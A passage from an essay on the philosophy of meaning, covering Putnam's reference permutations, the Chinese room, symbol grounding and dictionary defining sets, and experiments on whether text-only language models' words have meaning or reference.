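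Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries, and he took this absurdity to refute the view that truth is a correspondence between words and a world wholly independent of our minds. The problem for inferential theorists is narrower. Truth-preserving inferences apparently don't settle whether "cat" refers to cats or cherries.

### The two square roots of −1

The shuffle of the sprinters changes what "is Jamaican" applies to, so someone could block it by fixing the reference of that phrase. Mathematics has a case in which even this doesn't help. The number *i* is a square root of −1, and so is −*i*, because (−*i*)² = *i*². Suppose that we exchange every number *a* + *bi* for *a* − *bi*. Ordinary numbers such as 5 stay where they are, and sums and products still come out right. For example:

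(2 + 3*i*)(1 + *i*) = −1 + 5*i*

(2 − 3*i*)(1 − *i*) = −1 − 5*i*

The words "plus", "times" and "equals" and the names of all the ordinary numbers keep their usual reference. Only the reference of "*i*" and of expressions that depend on it changes. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro says in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism* that anything true of one root is true of the other.

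Adding the rule that *i* is "upper" and −*i* is "lower" does not separate the roots, because we would still have to settle which root "upper" applies to. If we exchange "upper" and "lower" along with the roots, the ambiguity returns. Drawing *i* above the line of ordinary numbers does not help either, because mathematicians could have drawn the picture upside down.

Shapiro suggests that "*i*" works more like the "*n*" in "let *n* be an even number" than like a name. Ordinary speech has similar expressions. In an example from the linguist Craige Roberts, someone whose chess set came with an extra pawn can say they never needed the extra pawn, although none of the nine pawns is the extra one. Shapiro's account is plausible for "*i*", since no calculation depends on which square root of −1 it refers to, but it is much less plausible for "Bolt".

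### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument raises a different doubt, about whether following rules could amount to understanding. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book. People outside pass him strings of characters, and he looks up their shapes in the book and passes other strings back. The people outside think they are having a perfect conversation in Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that no computer could understand Chinese just by running such a program, because the man has everything the program provides.

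According to the systems reply, the man only acts as a processor, and the whole system of man, book and characters understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted Searle's article in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981) and defended the systems reply. They thought the story tempts readers to identify with the man, who is at the wrong level. A program that could converse in Chinese would be far too complicated for anyone to memorise, and working through it by hand would take an enormous time. They described such stories as having knobs that set the simulation's material, detail and size, and the size and speed of the "demon" who runs it. Searle chose a human-sized demon who works slowly with symbols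 on paper. In an earlier story by the philosopher John Haugeland, a Chinese woman's nerve cells can no longer trigger one another, and a tiny, very fast demon does it for them. It is natural to say that the woman understands Chinese, even though the demon does not.

This is a good answer to Searle's inference from the man to the whole, and it also applies to the man who has memorised the book. If we ask him in Chinese what he likes to eat, the answer will come from the program and may differ from what he says in English. He seems to contain a second set of opinions he has no access to, so his failure to understand is poor evidence about them. But the reply doesn't establish that the whole system understands. The woman in Haugeland's story already spoke Chinese and had a lifetime of dealings with the world, whereas the room has only its rules.

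### The dictionary problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem. He asked how a system's symbols could have meaning in themselves instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who looks up a word finds more characters, looks those up too, and never gets beyond them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad targeted only systems that manipulate symbols, while Searle's argument also targets networks of simple units. Harnad thought the problem had a solution.

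*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution, which combines symbols with two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations preserve the form of what reaches the senses, and categorical ones keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. Together they connect a basic set of symbols with things in the world, and people can learn further symbols by combining the basic ones. In Harnad's example, a child who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from being told that it is a horse with stripes.

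How large the basic set has to be is a question for mathematics. Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, worked it out for a dictionary of fifteen words. Someone who already knows "bad", "light", "not", "or" and "thing" can learn the rest in four rounds:

| Round | Words that become definable |
|---|---|
| 1 | dark (not light), good (not bad) |
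| 2 | colour (dark or light), eatable (good) |
| 3 | fruit (eatable thing), red (dark colour), yellow (light colour) |
| 4 | apple (red fruit), tomato (red fruit), banana (yellow fruit) |

"Good" and "bad" define each other, as do "dark" and "light", while "not", "or" and "thing" each define themselves. The learner has to know a word from each of these five separate circles, so no set of fewer than five words is enough. Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that in any dictionary, a set of words is enough to define the rest if and only if it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions.

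In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) applied this principle to four English dictionaries. They drew an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. Then they repeatedly removed words that were not used in any remaining definition, until no such words were left. They searched the remaining words for the smallest set whose removal would break every circle of definitions.

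| Dictionary | Words | Left after the removals | Smallest defining set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, fewer than 2% of the words are enough to define all the others. The Cambridge and Longman learners' dictionaries supposedly use only 2,000 words in their definitions, but even that is several times more than necessary. No known method always finds the smallest such set quickly, and the sets found for the two largest dictionaries after several days of computing may be slightly too big. Each dictionary also has a vast number of different smallest sets.

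Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues simplified the task by using only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech and ignoring word order. They also left out words such as "if", which a learner would need in addition. In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025), Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi translate definitions into a notation that can label a word's senses separately, such as "admonish" meaning to warn and "admonish" meaning to scold.

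The studies count a word as definable if the learner knows every word in its definition, whether or not the definition picks out the right things. In the small dictionary, "apple" and "tomato" are both defined as "red fruit", so a learner who relied on definitions could not tell them apart. Real definitions are more careful but still approximate, and people probably have to learn many more than 373 words from experience. At least half of the words in the smallest sets come from a tightly connected core of common words that are, on average, no more concrete than the dictionary as a whole, so they are not all names of things a parent can point at. Harnad warns in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that lexicographers write for adults, so dictionaries are a poor guide to how children first learn words.

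### Richer networks and natural relations

An inferential theorist could hope that richer networks leave fewer sensible readings. When Hofstadter added an axiom schema to the pq-system, `q` could no longer mean "equals". "Rain" has inferential links with clouds, umbrellas, floods and harvests, and it's hard to think of anything but rain that fits them all. This is a good answer to ambiguities like the one in the pq-system, where two familiar readings compete, but not to Putnam's argument, in which the shuffle works however many sentences a language contains, or to Newman's, in which the relations can have any structure.

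Adding the sentence "'cat' refers to cats" to the network doesn't rule out the shuffle either, because we can reinterpret "refers" along with everything else. Putnam thought that any proposed constraint on reference would just be more theory to reinterpret. David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* that a constraint is a condition a reading has to meet, not another sentence it has to make true. If causes fix reference, a reading has to fit the actual causes, whatever the word "cause" refers to.

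Lewis's own constraint was that some properties are more natural than others and that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural ones. Being a cat is a more natural property than being a cherry in some circumstances, a cat in others and a quark in the rest. If properties really do differ in this way, the constraint rules out Putnam's strange reading of "cat" and Newman's ring of kettle, spoon, cat and moon.

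Newman had already rejected a similar idea because he thought it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world. Lewis accepted something close to this, and Button objects that nothing guarantees a single most natural reading of our best theory. Naturalness also can't distinguish *i* from −*i*, since exchanging them preserves every algebraic relation. Inferential theorists face a further problem, because naturalness belongs to things in the world and not to the rules for using symbols.

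### Perception and action

Harman's long-armed roles offer a more direct answer to Putnam. People say "that's Bolt" when they see Bolt, and they walk up to Bolt when they want Bolt's autograph. On the shuffled reading, they would be talking about Gatlin, who has nothing to do with either event. A few such connections can settle a great deal. If we fix only what "is faster than" refers to and keep the truth values of the sentences about the sprinters, "Bolt" must refer to the man who is faster than both others and "Gatlin" to the one who is slower than both. Newman likewise thought structure could become informative once we know which relation produces it.

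A theorist who appeals to long-armed roles must still say which causal connections matter. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) points out that uses of the word "gold" have causal connections with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as with gold. Harman's theory therefore faces the same problems as Fodor's and Dretske's, although inferences may help by excluding some candidates. For example, people infer that gold is a metal, which rules out shops. Button adds that causes cannot fix the reference of words for things that have no effects. If numbers have no effects, long-armed roles do not resolve the ambiguity of "*i*".

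Searle considered putting his room inside a robot with cameras and moving limbs. He argued that the man would receive the camera signals as more Chinese characters, so he would understand no more than before. That is true of the man, but rain would now trigger the robot's symbols for rain, whether or not he knew it. This connection strengthens the case that the symbols refer to things, and the systems reply again gives a reason not to judge the whole system by the man. Neither point shows that the robot understands. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) raises a related doubt about robots that learn to communicate. Their programmers decide what counts as success, so the goal comes from outside the robots, and their symbols may still mean something only to us.

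### Leaving reference to something else

Block can accept everything Newman and Putnam established, because his external factor accounts for reference. His explanation of how people think and act holds even if the same inferential role can be interpreted in different ways. But an opponent may say that thoughts are about things only because of the external factor.

Another way to avoid the problem is to deny that speakers ever have to choose among readings of their own words. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), which shares its title with Lewis's article, Bas van Fraassen argues that the paradox disappears once we consider who is using the language. An English speaker can say that "cat" refers to cats, and uses the word "cats" to say so. This fits well with Brandom's treatment of "refers" as a device for connecting claims. This approach explains why Putnam's argument doesn't trouble speakers, but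 it's less helpful to a scientist who examines someone else's brain and wants to know what makes one of its states about cats.

Theorists could also accept that nothing settles what most words refer to. *The Price of Inscrutability* argues that this would break the link between valid arguments and good reasoning. From "Bolt is Jamaican" and "Bolt is fast", we infer that some Jamaican is fast, which is a good inference only if "Bolt" refers to the same person both times. If nothing determines what the name refers to, it is unclear what could keep its reference the same in both premises. An inferential theorist could answer that the rules of the language require speakers to treat the two occurrences as the same name, so any acceptable interpretation must give them the same referent. That would secure the inference, but "Bolt" could still refer to another sprinter, such as Justin Gatlin, both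 times.

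## What systems trained only on text show

A language model trained only on text learns many relations among words but has no contact with the things the words are about. Both inferential theorists and their opponents have therefore used such models as a test. The model's words might have some meaning if the right relations among symbols are enough, but if meaning requires a connection with the world, they have none, or only what derives from the people who wrote the text.

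### The octopus and the postage stamp

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which words tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller took meaning to be the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns the world outside language, and concluded that nobody could learn this relation from the words alone.

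The argument has a stronger example than the bear. Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got nonsense, but later models trained on far more text give sensible advice about bears. Picking out a coconut from a pile of objects is a harder task for the octopus. However well it uses the word "coconut", it doesn't know what one looks like, and describing a coconut in other words doesn't help, because it has never encountered the things those words refer to either.

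In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) replied that Bender and Koller's argument shows that systems trained only on text lack reference, but assumes that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion" without having anything to point at. Even the concept of a postage stamp does not depend on familiar examples, since a country could issue stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model that connects stamps with payment, letters and delivery in the right ways has part of the concept's role. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as another part of a concept's role, one that some concepts have and others lack.

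One explanation of why predicting text might produce inferential roles is that text may preserve some of the relations among the thoughts of the people who wrote it. Similarly, physicists can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of one quantity over time.

The stamp example works well against the idea that a word's meaning is a collection of typical instances. It works less well against Bender and Koller, who could reply that people who understand "letter" and "pay" have handled letters and money. Piantadosi and Hill add that the right relations let a thinker work out what a word refers to, but Putnam's shuffled readings are a reason to doubt this.

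### Colours, months and places

Experiments can test how much of the world's structure text preserves. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites several studies in which text-only models encoded aspects of the geometry of CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from another part. In a second version, they rotated the colour space so that each name went with a different code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The right name was among the model's top three answers 36 per cent of the time in both versions.

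The model scored the same with the true assignment as with the rotated one, which suggests that it used the relations among colours and had not just memorised pairs of names and codes. Because those relations fitted both assignments, the sixty examples had to supply the connection between names and codes.

The match with human vision also depends on how people describe colours. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", had a peak match with CIELAB three to four times as high as descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". The match was strongest in the models' middle layers and weakened towards the output, where a model predicts the next word.

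For the calendar, there is a mathematical explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the fact that the months form a circle inside language models. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. Number the months *j* = 0 to 11, starting with January, and suppose that this holds exactly and that neighbouring months occur together most. The strongest pattern in the table of co-occurrences, apart from a constant, then gives month *j* the coordinates

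(cos(2π*j*/12), sin(2π*j*/12)).

The months lie on a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0), October at (0, −1) and the other months between them. The circle persists even if one removes every sentence that mentions two months. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to an underlying variable, such as the time of year, that affects many other words too.

Rotating the circle of months by one place leaves all the distances unchanged, so the circle alone doesn't determine which point stands for January. Links with "snow" and "Christmas" would determine it, but only if what those words stand for is already fixed.

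Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that a linear formula could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activity of the language model Llama-2 as it processed the place's name. They took this as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated their analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear near. Across nearly 40,000 places, the static vectors accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in coordinates, against 88 to 91 per cent for Llama-2. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from assigning places to the right country, and neither method ordered places well within a country.

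The decoding experiments provide better evidence for something like Hofstadter's triggering than for the roles in reasoning that Block requires. An inferential theorist may welcome the result because word associations are relations among symbols, but these associations are not inferences. "Lisbon" and "Porto" appear in similar contexts, although nothing about Porto follows from a fact about Lisbon.

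### Matching words with pictures without a key

If words and pictures have similar structures, it should be possible to match them without being told which picture goes with which word. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) treats this as a problem of pairing items so that their similarities agree. Suppose a text model rates "cat" and "dog" as 0.9 similar, "dog" and "car" as 0.3, and "cat" and "car" as 0.2. A vision model rates pictures 1 and 3 as 0.85 similar, 1 and 2 as 0.3, and 2 and 3 as 0.2. One can score a pairing π by

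Σ *s*(*i*, *j*) × *t*(π(*i*), π(*j*)),

where *s* is the similarity of two words, *t* is the similarity of the pictures paired with them, and the sum covers every pair of words. Pairing "dog" with picture 1, "car" with 2 and "cat" with 3 gives 0.765 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.895. Exchanging the cat and the dog gives 0.885, and the other pairings score lower still. With thousands of items, the number of pairings is astronomical, and in 2025 large-scale matching was still an open problem.

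*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports progress with vision and language models that researchers had trained separately. For an average item in a collection of captioned photographs, about 15 per cent of the candidates ended up closer than the true match, compared with 22 per cent for an earlier method and 50 per cent for random matching. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions, gets this down to 0.06 per cent. The blind match was still good enough to sort pictures into named categories far better than chance:

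| Set of pictures | What counts as correct | Chance | Blind match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | first guess | 10% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | any of five guesses | 5% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 categories) | any of five guesses | 5% | 26.5% |

The researchers found that relations among words narrow down which picture in their chosen set a word goes with, which is more than many critics of text-only models would have expected. These results do not refute Newman's objection that any collection has any structure you like under some relation, because the researchers chose the relation, similarity as measured by a vision model, in advance.

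The match does not by itself show that the word "cat" in the text model refers to cats. The text model does not use the match, which exists only because someone computed it afterwards. A structure can also match something without being about it. Stampe's photograph of Judy matches her twin Trudy too, but it is a photograph of Judy because of how it came about. This suggests looking at how a model's words came about as well.

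### Whether a model can borrow its reference

In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a language model's words might refer to things because the model got them from people who used them to refer to those things. For example, people who had seen cats wrote much of the text about cats. A person can refer to someone in the same way without knowing anything true about him. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. She has still said something about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it to refer to him.

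Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, answer that Lucy refers to Peano only because she intends to use the name as others do. Kripke noted that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark no longer refers to the emperor. Intentions also matter for ordinary words. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's outputs are meaningless because the model has no such intentions.

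They require little of an intention, which can be implicit. In Sita's case, this means roughly that her concept of the animal explains why she uses the word. This weak requirement makes the argument more plausible for people but harder to apply to models. They deny that models have implicit intentions partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses. That is true of the vector the model starts with, but its later layers adjust the vector to the surrounding words. Barenholtz contrasts this with static vectors, which represent "sharp" identically in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". If a model has different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these affect what it writes next, it has at least part of what Sita has, though it would still lack her acquaintance with bats.

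Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the reply that conceptual role gives a model's words their meaning, even for "and". An electrical gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high follows the same pattern as the rules for "and", but it does not express conjunction. They infer that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the strings it joins already express propositions. The example does not settle the dispute, because a role theorist can agree about the gate and still say that those strings get their content from their own roles, which are far richer than a voltage's.

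On their view, readers supply the meaning of a model's output, as they would if an ant crawling in the sand happened to trace a sentence. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald instead compare models to photocopiers, whose copies mean something because the originals do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if people had spoken a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings, training would have produced the same model. But a photocopier would also have produced the same copies in that case, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. A better objection is that a photocopier preserves a text someone wrote, whereas a model composes sentences that may never have had an author.

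Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, allow that models depend on human meaning but deny that they acquire any. They compare two routes from a question *h* to claims about the world. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. The model's answer is sound if

*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

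that is, if every claim the user finds in the output is one that a person could have drawn from the texts. An airline's chatbot fails this test if it invents a refund policy, even if it also gives the real one. People have an additional route to the world through experience, which models lack. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models get round the symbol grounding problem by exploiting texts that people have already grounded. They accept that a model may reproduce the relations among human concepts, as Piantadosi and Hill say, but hold that human concepts also depend on perception, action and the practice of giving reasons.

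The formula clearly defines one kind of error, but it does not support the conclusion about grounding, because Floridi and colleagues include the experience route in their account of people and omit it from their account of models. The omission is reasonable for models trained only on text. They also apply it to models with cameras, on the grounds that these process only digital representations of a scene. But a brain receives a scene as nerve signals, so they need to explain why an eye provides contact with the world and a camera does not. They appeal to the richness of human experience, which makes the argument depend on consciousness as much as on grounding.

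### What words leave out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a limit that applies however much text a model has processed. Let *M* be what a speaker means, *U* the words and *C* the context. Then

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the speaker means once we have the words. On the right, H(*M* | *U*, *C*) is the part that remains even in context, and I(*M*; *C* | *U*) is the part that context would remove. If there are *n* possible meanings, the probability *p* of recovering the right one from the words satisfies

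*p* ≤ 1 − (H(*M* | *U*) − H₂(*p*)) / log₂(*n* − 1),

where H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. Mandarin speakers, for example, often leave out a pronoun. If a sentence leaves five people equally likely to be its subject, H(*M* | *U*) is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Putting *p* = 0.2 on the right gives 1 − (2.32 − 0.72)/2 = 0.2, and no higher value of *p* satisfies the inequality. Even a perfect learner could do no better than guess.

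This makes part of Bender and Koller's argument exact, but the limit applies to people too, since someone who found the sentence on a scrap of paper would also have to guess what the speaker meant. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, and a model often has that in its prompt. Their theorem concerns how well anyone can tell what a speaker meant on one occasion and is compatible with a model's words having ordinary meanings.

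### A test built from Kripke's sceptic

Language models learn from a finite record of use, and Kripke's sceptic argued that such a record fits "quus" as well as "plus". Barman, Naim and Asher infer in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) that a good score on a fixed set of questions does not establish that a model has acquired a rule. So they test separately whether a model can state a rule and whether it can apply it. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to give the formula for her earnings, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*. It must then use its own formula to calculate the earnings of a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485.

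| Model | Solves the new problem directly | Uses its own formula | Uses its own formula, extended range of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models differ mainly when they have to apply what they have stated. In another test, Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a digit-by-digit rule for addition. The model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90.

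None of the ten models tested was a leading system in 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do. Mistakes also do not prove that a model lacks the right rule, because a model that slips on long numbers may be following the rule badly, like the child who forgets to carry. A perfect score would not satisfy the sceptic either, because every test is finite. The experiments do distinguish right answers from right methods, which matters to anyone who thinks meaning lies in how a system reasons.

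### Models that see and act

The leading models are no longer trained only on text. Cheng and Cotterell point out that developers also train them on people's judgements of their answers. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use "language model" for systems that may also process images and issue commands to tools. A model that describes a photograph of a coconut, or runs a program and reads the error message, makes something like what Sellars called language-entry and language-departure moves. The roles of its symbols extend further into the world than those of the octopus's symbols. Its successes are therefore weaker evidence that relations among words are enough, since they may come from the pictures, the feedback or the tools.

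### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter at first judged language systems by their mistakes. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (*The Atlantic*, 2018), he tested Google Translate on a passage about a couple who own two of everything, "his" and "hers". The French version lost the contrast because French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner. A human translator would have noticed that the passage no longer made sense. Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without understanding it.

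Hofstadter was equally harsh about GPT-3 in *The Economist* in June 2022. When he and his colleague David Bender asked it for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. But GPT-3 would often reject such questions if its instructions warned that some might be nonsense, so they were a less decisive test than they seemed.

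By the summer of 2023, Douglas Hofstadter's tone was very different. He told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared computers would soon leave humanity behind. He had not imagined that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had pictured symbols that trigger one another again and again. A language model does work in one direction while it computes a word, but each word it produces becomes part of its next input, which creates a loop through the text.

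In *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI*, published in *The Atlantic* that July, Hofstadter examined an essay in which GPT-4 explained, in his voice, why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found the style nothing like his own and the story of the book's origin wrong. He was alarmed by how capable the systems had become, but he still did not admire their writing, and he did not offer a new account of what would give their symbols meaning.
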